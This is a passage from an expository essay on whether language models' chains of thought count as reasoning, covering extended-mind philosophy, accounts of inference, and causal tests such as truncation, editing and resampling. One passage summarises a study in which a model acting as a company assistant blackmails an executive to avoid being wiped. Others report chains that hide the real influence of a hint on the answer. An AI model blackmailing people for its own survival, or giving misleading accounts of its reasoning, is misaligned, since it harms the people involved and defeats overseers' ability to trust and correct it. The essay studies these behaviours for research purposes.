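A more important difference is that Rupert can contrast the notebook with a memory in the head that does a similar job. People can keep track of a long conversation without notes, and would soon fall behind if they had to write everything down and search for it. A model has no such separate memory, because the text determines everything that one pass leaves for the next. Facts stored in the weights do differ from the chain, since changing them takes training, but they differ from the activations of a single pass in the same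 way.

Clark also imagines a world where neuroscientists spent half a century studying only the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. When they finally looked at the rest of the brain, some philosophers insisted that only the hippocampus thinks and that everything else merely supplies its inputs and receives its outputs. Someone who has studied only single forward passes could make a similar mistake about the generation loop. The comparison is imperfect because the rest of the brain is active, while a row of tokens does nothing until a pass reads it. Clark accepts such an asymmetry, and doubts that a cognitive system could consist entirely of things like notebooks.

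Rupert's alternative, that external text aids reasoning without being part of it, could therefore still be true of chains of thought, but his evidence supports it less for them than for humans. The reply about single-pass heuristics holds whether or not he is right, because it doesn't assume that the text is part of the reasoning.

### Digital Andy

The closest published case to a chain of thought is a chatbot built to answer questions about Andy Clark's philosophy. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, split 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, into 7,931 paragraphs and put them in a database. When someone asks the chatbot a question, a program finds the 20 paragraphs closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt of an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5. The researchers call the result Digital Andy and ask whether the database extends the model as the notebook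 extends Otto. (Readers who dislike calling a language model cognitive can take the question to be about extended computation instead, they suggest.)

The model may not need the retrieved paragraphs, a difficulty Smart and colleagues call the redundancy problem. When the researchers turned off retrieval and asked "Who is Otto?", the model commented on the name's Germanic origins. But when they also told it to impersonate Clark, it correctly identified Otto as the character in the thought experiment, so it must have learned about him in training.

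To assess it, they give Inga a notebook too. She could remember the museum's address, but this time she looks it up. They see no reason to treat her differently from Otto. Similarly, a person who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper even if they could have done it in their head. It would be different if Inga read the address but ignored it and relied on her memory, because then the notebook would have contributed nothing.

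The redundancy problem is serious only if the model ignores the retrieved text, and Digital Andy evidently didn't always ignore it. The model gave a proper answer about Clark's cat, Lolo, only when the program had found a paragraph that mentioned the cat.

The other difficulty, which Smart and colleagues call the agency problem, is that Otto opens his own notebook, whereas in Digital Andy a separate program searches the database, writes the prompt, calls the model and passes on the answer. One could just as well regard the model as an extension of the program. For this reason, they conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though a footnote says this is the lead author's view and the three disagree about how much the problem matters. They had also asked Digital Andy about both problems, and its answers presented neither as an obstacle. They think the agency problem largely disappears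 in newer systems, where the model itself starts a search when it is unsure of an answer.

A chain that a model writes for itself also avoids the agency problem. The network produces the content, and a reasoning model normally starts and ends its chain on its own. Ordinary software does pick each token and add it to the input, but unlike Digital Andy's search program, it only draws from the network's own probabilities and contributes nothing except chance.

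The redundancy problem remains, and the four claims about written steps help show where it arises. If a model writes a chain for a sum it could have done in one pass, the computational claim is false for that sum, but by the reasoning about Inga, the constitutive claim can still be true. If the model ignores the chain and gets the answer another way, the causal claim is false, and so the constitutive claim is false too. *The Library Theorem* makes the same distinction for its indexed files, classing a model that already knows the answer and ignores the index as a closed system rather than an extended one.

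In one respect the problem is harder to rule out for chains than for Digital Andy. Smart and colleagues point out that one could fill a database with unpublished work that the model can't have seen in training. A chain that the model writes itself has no such outside source. Apart from the random choices, everything in it comes from the question and the weights, which the network has before it writes a word. The chain can help only by containing results that the network had not computed when it began writing, or by giving it more positions at which to compute.

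If a problem is too deep for a single forward pass, a model that reliably solves it must have used its tokens to carry some intermediate results. For easier problems, the only way to find out whether the model used its text is to change the text. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), which analyses language models as machines with several tapes, notes that later computation may ignore a chain of thought and proposes changing the text as a test.

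### Where the system ends

All of this treats the chain as outside the model, as the notebook is outside Otto. Whether it is outside depends on what counts as the model. If the model is the network during one forward pass, it ends with a list of probabilities and the chain is outside it, so the constitutive claim needs something like the extended-mind argument. If the model is the whole generation loop, the claim doesn't need that argument, because the chain is the loop's internal memory, just as a computer's memory is part of the computer.

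Some researchers place a model's chain of thought outside the model and others place it inside, often without comment. *Understanding LLM Failures* describes a chain as hidden computation moved out into a public sequence of tokens, and *Opening the Black Box* calls it external memory. But *The Library Theorem* argues that files extend a transformer because they do the job of a larger context window, the text a model can take in at once. This argument treats text in the window, including any chain, as already inside the model.

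Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, suggests asking which components produce a particular behaviour, which is a better question than where the one true edge of a mind lies. A single pass can predict the next word of a proverb, but almost everything else that people say models do requires the loop of repeated passes. One pass can't even write a sentence. The outcome rewards used to train reasoning models also depend on an answer that takes many passes to reach.

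A single pass is also a poor counterpart to Otto, because Otto reads his own notes, while a pass never reads the token it produced. The closest counterpart is the network with its fixed weights, which runs repeatedly, like the person at Levy and colleagues' whiteboard.

These are good reasons to treat the loop as the system, but they don't establish the constitutive claim, that the chain is part of the reasoning. A person can't do sums without a heart, and the heart is inside the body, but it isn't part of the arithmetic. Likewise, a chain could be in the loop's memory while something else produces the answer. Adams and Aizawa's objection, that a thing can influence a process without being part of it, applies to components inside a system as well as to things outside it.

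Whether the chain is called external or internal depends on where the model's boundary is drawn, but under the parity principle this makes no difference. Either way, the constitutive claim depends on whether the chain plays the role the argument requires and whether that role counts as reasoning. The extended-mind argument removes only the objection that text can't be part of a model's reasoning because it lies outside the network, which doesn't arise for people who already think of the loop as the model.

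### Borrowed and deleted chains

In ordinary use, the same network writes a chain and reads it while working on one problem, but thought experiments can separate these features. Suppose a person writes out the ones and tens columns of 4,786 + 2,957, including the carries, and a model continues from the hundreds column. Every later forward pass would be the same if the model had written those tokens itself. The parity principle may therefore seem to imply that the first two columns are part of the model's reasoning in both cases.

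The model's passes produced the earlier columns in only one of the cases. When a person supplies those columns, they influence the model but the model doesn't influence them, as with the question, and the model's own reasoning starts at the hundreds column. One could still describe all four columns as one calculation by a person and a model together. Clark and Chalmers allow for thinking that extends across people who rely on and trust each other, such as a very close couple, or a regular customer and the waiter who remembers their favourite meals.

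Clark and Chalmers also ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, but they don't answer. There is good reason to want some condition about where the text came from, because without one, Rupert points out, anyone who trusts directory assistance would already believe every telephone number it could give them. Rupert reports the philosopher William Lycan's suggestion that the subject must have caused the marks, but doubts that this is enough, since a person can create a huge database with one keystroke without knowing what is in it. A chain of thought that a model wrote itself meets Lycan's condition, but the columns supplied by a person don't.

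When an experiment edits a chain of thought, part of the chain no longer comes from the model. The experiment can still test the causal claim, because the network computes the same thing from the same tokens wherever they came from. But it may matter if the model would never have written the edited text, since it might process such text differently from its usual steps.

A chain copied from another model raises a further problem, because the second model may use the tokens differently. Suppose the function that adds 10 to every Catalan number produces the text 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and this is given to the function that uses ordinary numbers. The next Catalan number is 132, but the ordinary function doesn't subtract the 10s before adding up the products, so it writes 2,032. The text works as memory for the first function but not for the second, so whether a text is part of a reasoning process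 depends partly on what reads it, not only on its content or origin. Some of Sullivan and Koller's models had a milder form of this problem with each other's chains.

If the second model reads the chain correctly and the last line already contains the answer, the model only has to copy that answer. The reasoning took place in the first model's loop, and the second model is like a person who looks something up once in a guidebook. If two models regularly continued each other's chains, it would make more sense to treat them as one system with two networks. If the second model has the same weights as the first, copying the chain to it is no different from pausing and restarting the first model.

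Finally, suppose that software deletes the chain after the model has answered 7,743, and the user then asks what the model carried into the hundreds column. Deleting the chain can't change whether the written carries were part of the reasoning, just as burning a sheet of paper doesn't change how someone did the sum on it. But the model can no longer consult them, so it has to redo the sum or produce a plausible story, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked how it had added 36 and 59.

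Clark and Chalmers's conditions on Otto's notebook allow for interruptions. Otto showers without his notebook and can't read it in the dark, but he doesn't lose his beliefs each time, any more than Inga does when she falls asleep. Permanently deleting a chain of thought is different, because the information will not be there when the model needs it. The carries may have been part of how the model solved the problem, but it no longer remembers them. When Anthropic's system restores an encrypted chain to the input at the next turn, the model is more like Otto when he gets his notebook back after a shower.

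## Philosophical accounts of reasoning applied to a chain of tokens

The extended-mind argument can give a model's text the same status as the computation inside the network, but it can't show that either is reasoning. That depends on what reasoning is. Some philosophers define it in a way that excludes every machine, while others use definitions that a single forward pass might meet.

To compare these accounts, suppose a user writes, "If Tam is a vorn, then Tam is a plimmet. Tam is a vorn. What else is Tam?" A model that answers directly writes "Tam is a plimmet", and one forward pass produces the last word, assuming each invented word is a single token. A model that uses a chain of thought might first write, "The condition is that Tam is a vorn. Tam is a vorn, so the condition is met. Therefore Tam is a plimmet."

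Both answers fit modus ponens, the logical rule that "Q" follows from "if P, then Q" and "P". Because the words are invented, the model can't have learned in training that vorns are plimmets.

### Boghossian's taking condition

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives the most demanding account. In its example, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian holds that this is an inference only if the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. He calls this the taking condition.

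Reasoning requires more than premises that cause a conclusion. Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he doesn't treat it as a reason to believe the second.

A single forward pass seems to be in the same position. The premises make "plimmet" the most probable next word, but this doesn't show that anything takes the premises to support that word. Boghossian also requires inference to be something a person does, rather than something that happens in a part of them.

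Unlike the direct answer, the chain includes a statement that the condition is met. Later passes can use that statement, but Boghossian's discussion of a puzzle by Lewis Carroll shows why taking premises to support a conclusion must involve more than such a statement. If a thinker had to add "the conclusion follows from these premises" as another premise, they would then need to know that the conclusion follows from the longer list, and so on without end. Similarly, when the model writes "so the condition is met", some forward pass still has to produce "plimmet" from the longer text.

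Taking the premises to support the conclusion must therefore be something other than another sentence in the chain. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, suggests that it is a feeling, rather than a belief, that the conclusion follows. Nobody has shown that language models have such feelings. Words like "clearly" or "therefore" in a chain are poor evidence of them, because models learn from text in which people use these words.

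Boghossian later excluded machines altogether. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he limits "inference" to processes for which we can hold the reasoner responsible. Nobody is directly responsible for how well they digest, and we don't hold machines responsible for their conclusions either. This excludes the chain as well as the forward pass. However, he presents the restriction as a choice of subject, made because epistemology is concerned with how well people manage their beliefs. He accepts that a less demanding notion may suit what we call inference in animals and machines.

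Other philosophers reject the condition even for people. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that it can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference.

### Bare inferential transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, look for a kind of inference that can be fast and unconscious without being mere association. They call it a bare inferential transition. A step from state A to state B is one if it meets three conditions:

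- A and B are discursive, which means that they have parts in the way a sentence does.
- A rule built into the system leads from A to B because of how those parts are arranged.
- Nothing else is responsible for the step.

The sentence "bananas are often yellow" has one correct division into meaningful parts, whereas a picture of a banana can be cut up anywhere and each piece still shows part of the scene. A rule is built in if the system follows it whenever it applies, apart from performance errors such as running out of memory. Because the system doesn't have to represent the rule, this account avoids Carroll's regress. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that such a rule belongs to the "architecture", but they use the word differently from engineers, and a rule that a network learned and stored in its weights could qualify.

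As evidence that people make such transitions, they cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if P, then Q" and then saw "P" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice it. This made "Q" easier to process. Flashing "Q" instead didn't make "P" easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. An association between "P" and "Q" would probably have worked in either direction.

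Language models can draw conclusions that don't follow from their premises. In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) gave 13 open-weight models 7,600 prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". They then changed the second sentence to "Sam made dinner", which doesn't imply that Ann had lunch. Most of the models usually completed both versions, writing "Sam made dinner" after the first and "Ann had lunch" after the second.

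Two copying mechanisms already found in language models could by themselves produce this pattern. One favours the name that has appeared only once, and the other copies the words that followed that name earlier. A similar mechanism would output "plimmet" for the question about Tam, but it would output "vorn" if the second premise were "Tam is a plimmet". So a correct answer to one such question is very weak evidence of modus ponens.

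Chan and colleagues didn't look inside the models to check whether they used these mechanisms. They also tested only base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to answer questions correctly. They argue that the results can't be assumed to hold for models with that further training, which include all reasoning models.

Even if a forward pass follows the right rule, its activations may not have sentence-like parts. Millière and Buckner leave open whether they do in the small transformer that learned to trace variables through programs. They also describe evidence that language models have a general circuit for syllogisms (arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C"), which stored knowledge can override when it conflicts with the conclusion. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, interference from another system is a performance error that leaves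 the rule in place, but a belief can't block a built-in rule. It isn't obvious whether the model's stored knowledge is more like another system or a belief.

The chain meets the first condition much more clearly, because it consists of sentences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are writing about mental representations, though, so one also has to accept that written text can play that role. The second condition is still hard to meet, because a model that has a conditional and its first half in the input doesn't always write the second half. In the middle of a story, there is usually no reason for it to. The rule would have to be one that the model follows when it is working on a problem.

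The third condition is a version of the causal claim. If the user had also written "I think Tam is a plimmet", and the model had written "plimmet" because of that, the sentences about vorns would not have caused the conclusion, however good the argument looked.

Writing a chain can also turn an association into an inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured". They count it as an inference only if the thinker also thinks that red things are coloured and uses that thought; otherwise it is just a link between two ideas. Suppose a model learned about vorns in training, and a user writes only "Tam is a vorn. What else is Tam?" A pass that goes straight to "plimmet" may be using a learned link between the words. If the model first writes "If something is a vorn, it is a plimmet", and later passes use that sentence, the chain supplies the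 missing premise for the rule to work on.

### Content-specific computation and the lower bound

Shea's *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* distinguishes content-specific from non-content-specific computation. Millière and Buckner explain that a content-specific computation depends on the particular contents of its inputs and outputs. For example, a model may have learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A non-content-specific computation applies the same procedure whatever the contents are, as modus ponens does.

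By this test, a single pass can do more than associate words, because the network can't rely on a learned link between "vorn" and "plimmet" and has to use the positions of the words in the sentences. But the copying mechanisms don't depend on particular names either. They produce fallacies as readily as valid conclusions, so a procedure's generality doesn't show that it is the right one.

A single pass and the whole chain can be judged differently when each step is familiar. In column addition, going from 6 + 7 to 13 may be a content-specific lookup, while the procedure for moving from column to column is the same for all digits. The chain in the example about Tam does not divide the work this way. It restates the premises, but a single pass still has to pick out "plimmet".

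Reasoning also does not have to be free of content-specific steps. Shea holds that human conceptual reasoning combines content-specific steps with steps that are not content-specific. People are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they believe its conclusion, and Millière and Buckner report that language models make the same kind of mistake. If every influence of content disqualified a process as reasoning, much human reasoning would not count.

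Buckner's account, proposed in 2019, is the least demanding. It sets a "lower bound" for inference that would include flexible thinking in animals without language. Millière and Buckner explain that meeting this bound requires neither sentence-like representations nor logical rules. An animal can infer by judging how similar a situation is to others, using heuristics that work well in its environment. The equivalent in a language model would be general procedures that respond to structure in its activations, rather than just memorised input-output pairs.

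The arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found each apply to many problems, and together they usually give the right answer. Buckner's account allows inference to consist of heuristics like these, so someone who accepts it could find reasoning within a single forward pass without appealing to the chain of tokens.

*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) offers a similarly broad account, in which inference is a transition we can evaluate as rational or not, given information relevant to the organism. This account may include some artificial systems, but it is hard to say what information is relevant to an organism when the system is a language model.

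| Account | One pass that writes "plimmet" | The whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Boghossian's taking condition | Not inference | Not inference, though the text can state that the premises support the conclusion |
| Bare inferential transitions | Doubtful, because activations may lack sentence-like parts | Possible, if a logical rule leads from the written premises to the conclusion |
| Shea's distinction | Non-content-specific | Non-content-specific, and can be so in other tasks even where single steps are not |
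| Buckner's lower bound | Inference, if the procedure is general and responds to structure | The same |

On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the chain is therefore more likely than the forward pass to count as reasoning in this example. Shea's distinction can separate the two in longer tasks. The other two accounts do not distinguish between them.

### Inner speech and the economy of language

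These accounts don't explain why writing in a human language should be a good way to reason. Two philosophers have suggested answers that draw on language models.

Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, compares a language model to inner speech, the silent talking to oneself that many people do when they think. The psychologist Jean Piaget regarded children's talking to themselves as immature communication that they grow out of. Lev Vygotsky thought it helps them plan and pay attention, and later becomes silent. Buckner sides with Vygotsky and cites an experiment in which adults who had to keep repeating sentences became worse at finding their bearings when they had to combine the shape of a space with other cues.

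Buckner sees a language model as one component whose sentences could coordinate others, not as a general intelligence by itself. In a robot built by Google researchers, one program described the scene in words, another reported whether each action had succeeded, and a language model used this text to choose the next action. When a block was too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

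An ordinary chain of thought is a more limited kind of inner speech, because the same network writes and reads it. But Buckner discusses a proposal by Prystawski, Li and Goodman that its intermediate steps could still help by connecting facts that never appeared together in training. If some documents link vorns with plimmets and others link plimmets with zeddles, a model may have no good direct estimate of whether a vorn is a zeddle. Writing "plimmet" in between lets it use two links it has learned well.

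The comparison with people also suggests that written steps aren't essential to reasoning. Some people report almost no inner speech. In a study Buckner describes, they did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not noticeably worse at switching between tasks. He concludes that inner speech is one of several ways to think. He leaves open whether a model's sentences can count as steps of reasoning without other components to check and control them.

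Systems trained without language can play Go or recognise faces, but Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects. He thinks this is because natural language leaves out most of what doesn't matter. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store as text, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million, most of which describe such things as the thief's clothes and the look of the street. Predicting what will happen next is much easier with fewer details to predict, which is why Rothschild says natural language makes general inference "computationally tractable".

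Rothschild wrote the chapter before reasoning models appeared. In a note to a version edited in May 2026, he says that these models support his conclusions. He doesn't explain why, but the connection is fairly clear, since they improved by producing more language before they answer. His argument also suggests that the small capacity of a token may be useful, because a model that can pass on only a little has to select what matters.

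Rothschild's argument is about language with its ordinary meaning, so it applies less well to chains that have drifted into gibberish. It also doesn't show that models reason in Boghossian's sense, because Rothschild asks only whether a system produces reasonable conclusions and deliberately sets aside whether it has the mental states that accompany reasoning in people. He also says what would prove him wrong, such as a system trained on video without any language that could continue a scene in a way that showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's aims.

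### The case against the word "reasoning"

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that researchers should stop using the word "reasoning" for what transformers do. Dictionaries and research papers typically define reasoning as thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. Højer thinks researchers have instead come to apply the word to text that looks like worked steps, whatever process produced it.

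He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes the current text x and gives a probability κ(y | x) for each possible continuation y. Training adjusts κ to match patterns in data, and nothing in it enforces logic. If the model seems to follow a rule, that is because the data contained regularities resembling it.

Højer also proposes a way to measure how closely a model follows a rule such as modus ponens. For every text x from which the rule leads to y, the model should satisfy

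κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small number. If the model gives "plimmet" a probability of 0.97, δ has to be at least 0.03. Its probabilities should also stay nearly the same when someone changes the text in a way that makes no logical difference, for instance by putting "Tam is a vorn" before the conditional. But Højer holds that even a good result would show only that κ is stable. He recommends the word "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from data. (This could confuse philosophers, since Boghossian uses the same word for a kind of reasoning.)

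Højer is right that written reasoning steps don't establish that a logical process produced them, and that training doesn't guarantee consistency. Describing token generation as a Markov process adds little to this, because it means only that the next token depends on the current text. The next state of a program that checks proofs also depends on its current state, and the program follows logical rules perfectly.

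The argument from training is also weaker than it looks, because learning to predict text may require a network to develop other abilities. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that it learned by predicting them. Reasoning models also receive further training that rewards correct answers, so matching a body of text is no longer their only objective. Reasoning can't require a guarantee of consistency either, since people reason without one.

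Evidence about the process would answer Højer better. A model that only copied the unrepeated term could score well on his modus ponens measure, so researchers should also test that the model does not conclude that Tam is a vorn from the fact that Tam is a plimmet. If it passed both tests with many invented words, they could look inside the network for a mechanism that responds to the form of the argument, and check that disabling it removes the ability. For a chain, they would also have to show that the model uses its written conclusions as premises. If the model is also given the rule that plimmets are zeddles and has written "Tam is a plimmet", it should stop concluding that Tam is a zeddle when someone deletes that sentence and the premises that led to it.

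## Whether the written steps cause the answer

To test whether the written steps in a chain of thought affect the model's answer, researchers have to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. Reading the chain is not enough to tell whether the model used it.

### What each test measures

| Test | What the experimenter does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Stops the chain after some step and makes the model answer at once | Whether the text so far is enough to produce the answer |
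| Editing | Changes a step, then lets the model continue or makes it answer | Whether what comes next follows the changed step |
| Resampling | Removes a step and lets the model write on from there, many times | Whether writing this step, and not some other, changes the final answer |
| Reading the probability | Cuts the chain after every step and records how probable the answer is | When the model settles on its answer |

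Experimenters cut a chain short and add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to prompt an answer. If the model gives the same answer as it did after the full chain, it didn't need the missing steps. It may not have needed the earlier steps either, so experimenters also ask for an answer with no chain.

Editing and resampling both replace a step, but they are different tests because an edit may insert words the model would never have written, whereas in resampling the model writes the replacement itself.

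### Tests on short chains

Anthropic researchers tried several of these tests before reasoning models existed. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave eight multiple-choice benchmarks to a chat model with 175 billion parameters, whose chains were only about four sentences long. They truncated each chain after each sentence in turn. In a separate test, they had another model write a mistake into one sentence and let the first model continue from there.

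In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, the model then calculated 6%. That was not one of the answer options, and the model picked 4.67%.

The table shows four of the tests. The last two columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or edited the chain.

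| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model depended on its chain for many of the algebra problems but hardly ever for the easy science questions, which it could answer without one. The logic questions show that a chain can influence answers without improving them much. The model often changed its answer because of what it had written, but its accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

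Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by measuring how often a chain of thought changed the answer. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They then gave the models sums of 2 to 16 numbers, where they could control the difficulty. The chain made less difference for larger models and for easier sums.

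### Sentences that change the course of a chain

Reasoning models write far longer chains, in which they make plans, start again and check their results. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

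For each sentence S, they had the model continue the chain 100 times with S in place and 100 times from just before it. They left out continuations in which the model replaced S with a sentence of much the same meaning, and compared the final answers:

importance(S) = Σ p′(a) × ln(p′(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations with S that end in answer a, p′(a) is the share without S, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose 60% of continuations with S end in 19 and 40% end in 20, while without S, 20% end in 19 and 80% end in 20. The importance of S is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.33. It would be 0 if the shares were the same with and without S.

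One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, which would make 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count. In the chain examined, the model was on course to answer 20 until sentence 13, where it began converting the number to decimal first. It got 419,430, calculated from this that there must be 19 digits, found that this conflicted with its earlier result, and eventually explained the conflict.

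Resampling showed that sentence 13 was the turning point, since continuations that included it were far more likely to reach the answer 19. Cutting the chain there and forcing an answer showed no sign of this effect, because at that point the model has planned to convert the number but has not yet done so.

Across all the chains, cutting them short made calculations look most important, while resampling made sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt look more important. These results are compatible because once a plan is in the text, the model will probably redo a calculation that the experimenter removes.

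A second study, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), measured how persistently an idea reappears after the sentence expressing it is removed. In the test scenario, a model acting as a company's assistant learns that an executive is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair. In some chains, the model resorted to blackmail. The researchers removed a sentence, let the model continue, and removed any later sentence with the same meaning, repeating this until the idea no longer appeared.

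Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four removals, and their absence barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Planning sentences were harder to eliminate, but eliminating them had a much larger effect. A single removal would have understated that effect, because the model wrote the plan again later.

Macar and colleagues also found that a chain can influence an answer while leaving out the reason for it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured option B. For each of 40 questions, they picked a chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue.

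The model chose the hinted answer more often as more of the chain was copied into a prompt without the hint, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices in the chain, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, and the copied text carried that influence into the new prompt. The written steps in these chains therefore cause the answer, but a reader would not learn from them why the model chose it.

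### Decorative steps

Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' chains had minimal causal impact on the models' answers to mathematics questions, according to Quanta Magazine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell summed up such findings for the magazine by saying that much of the text isn't useful and "you can actually take it out."

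The study is by Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They edited steps by making small random changes to the numbers, then made the model answer immediately after the edited step. Because other steps might make up for the damage, they did this twice for each step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The True-Thinking Score is

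TTS = ½ (|a| + |b|)

where a is the change in the probability of the model's original answer when only this step is edited, and b is the change when the earlier steps contain altered numbers too.

Suppose that editing a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.98 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.40 to 0.10 when they aren't. Then a is 0.01, b is 0.30, and the score is their average, 0.155. The first comparison alone would suggest that the step has almost no effect, although it can support the answer when the earlier steps aren't intact.

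Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative steps were mixed in with influential ones, and some were checks. In some cases, the researchers changed numbers early in a chain and left a later, correct check intact, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

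The researchers also deleted steps from finished chains and asked for the answer again. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but quickly got worse when they removed the highest-scoring ones. Weiyan Shi, a co-author, told Quanta that people reviewing chains should be careful, because the text may not be linked to the final output.

That warning is sensible, but "decorative" is too strong for some of these steps. The score depends on what the model answers right after the step, so it has the same limitation as cutting the chain at sentence 13. A step that prepares for a later calculation will score low if the model can't yet use it to answer. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

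Deleting steps from a finished chain has a different weakness. In the example with five shuffled objects, the model writes the order after each swap and ends with C A D B E. If someone deletes every row except the last, the model can still read off the right answer, even though it may have needed each deleted row to write the next one. The deletion shows only that the model doesn't need the earlier rows once it has the last one.

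The most direct evidence that models can disregard a written step comes from changing their internal activations. Zhao and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations for high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the activations for an edited step that hadn't affected the answer. In a model based on Qwen-2.5, doing this at the most effective layer turned 55% of the correct answers to one set of competition problems into wrong ones, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The words stayed the same, so whether a model uses a step depends on more than what the step contains.

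### The commitment boundary

A chain can also contain text that doesn't affect the answer, because the model keeps writing after it has found the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point where this begins in three open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, using mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

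Researchers cut each chain after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. For example, if the confidence after six successive sentences is 0.22, 0.25, 0.24, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96, the boundary is the fourth sentence.

Confidence in the answer usually rose suddenly. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times as big as the second largest. Gemma often reached the boundary after only 13% to 23% of its chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Confidence then stayed high, though the models kept writing phrases that suggested hesitation or checking. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the process without affecting the result.

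They also trained a small detector to recognise from a model's activations when the model had settled on an answer, so that software could stop the chain. On the mathematics problems, this typically shortened the chain by 35% for gpt-oss-20b, 48% for Qwen and 55% for Gemma, with little loss of accuracy overall.

The text before the boundary may still contribute to the answer. In many chains, the model's confidence was high for one or more other answers before it shifted to the final one. These chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Scalena and colleagues deliberately excluded chains that made little difference to the model's confidence, as well as problems the model could solve without a chain, so their results describe when useful chains affect that confidence but don't measure how often chains are useful.

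It is also less clear that the text after the boundary does nothing. When a model checks its answer and finds no mistake, its confidence may hardly change, but the same kind of check could have corrected a wrong answer in another run. A smoke detector that stays silent for a year isn't useless. And in one of the researchers' own tests, they changed a share of the numbers on one side of the boundary and counted how often gpt-oss-20b still gave its original answer to hard mathematics problems:

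| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more than the text after it. But changing half the numbers in the later text altered the answer in 28% of runs, even though the model could have given the original answer without any of that text. Editing the later text therefore suggests that it helps cause the answer, even though cutting it suggests that it is irrelevant.

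### Backup routes and inserted text

To see how two tests can disagree like this, imagine two models that each write "4 + 7 = 11" in a chain and then answer 11. Model A normally copies the written result, but if the result looks wrong, it does the sum again. Model B normally ignores the written result because it already knows the answer, but if the text disagrees with it, it goes along with the text. An experimenter changes the written 11 to 12:

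| | Original run | After the edit | What the edit suggests | What happened originally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 11, from the text | 11, from a new calculation | It ignores the step | It used the step |
| Model B | 11, from memory | 12, from the text | It relies on the step | It ignored the step |

Editing the step leads to the wrong conclusion in both cases. Deleting it doesn't help, because both models would then answer 11, one by calculating and the other from memory.

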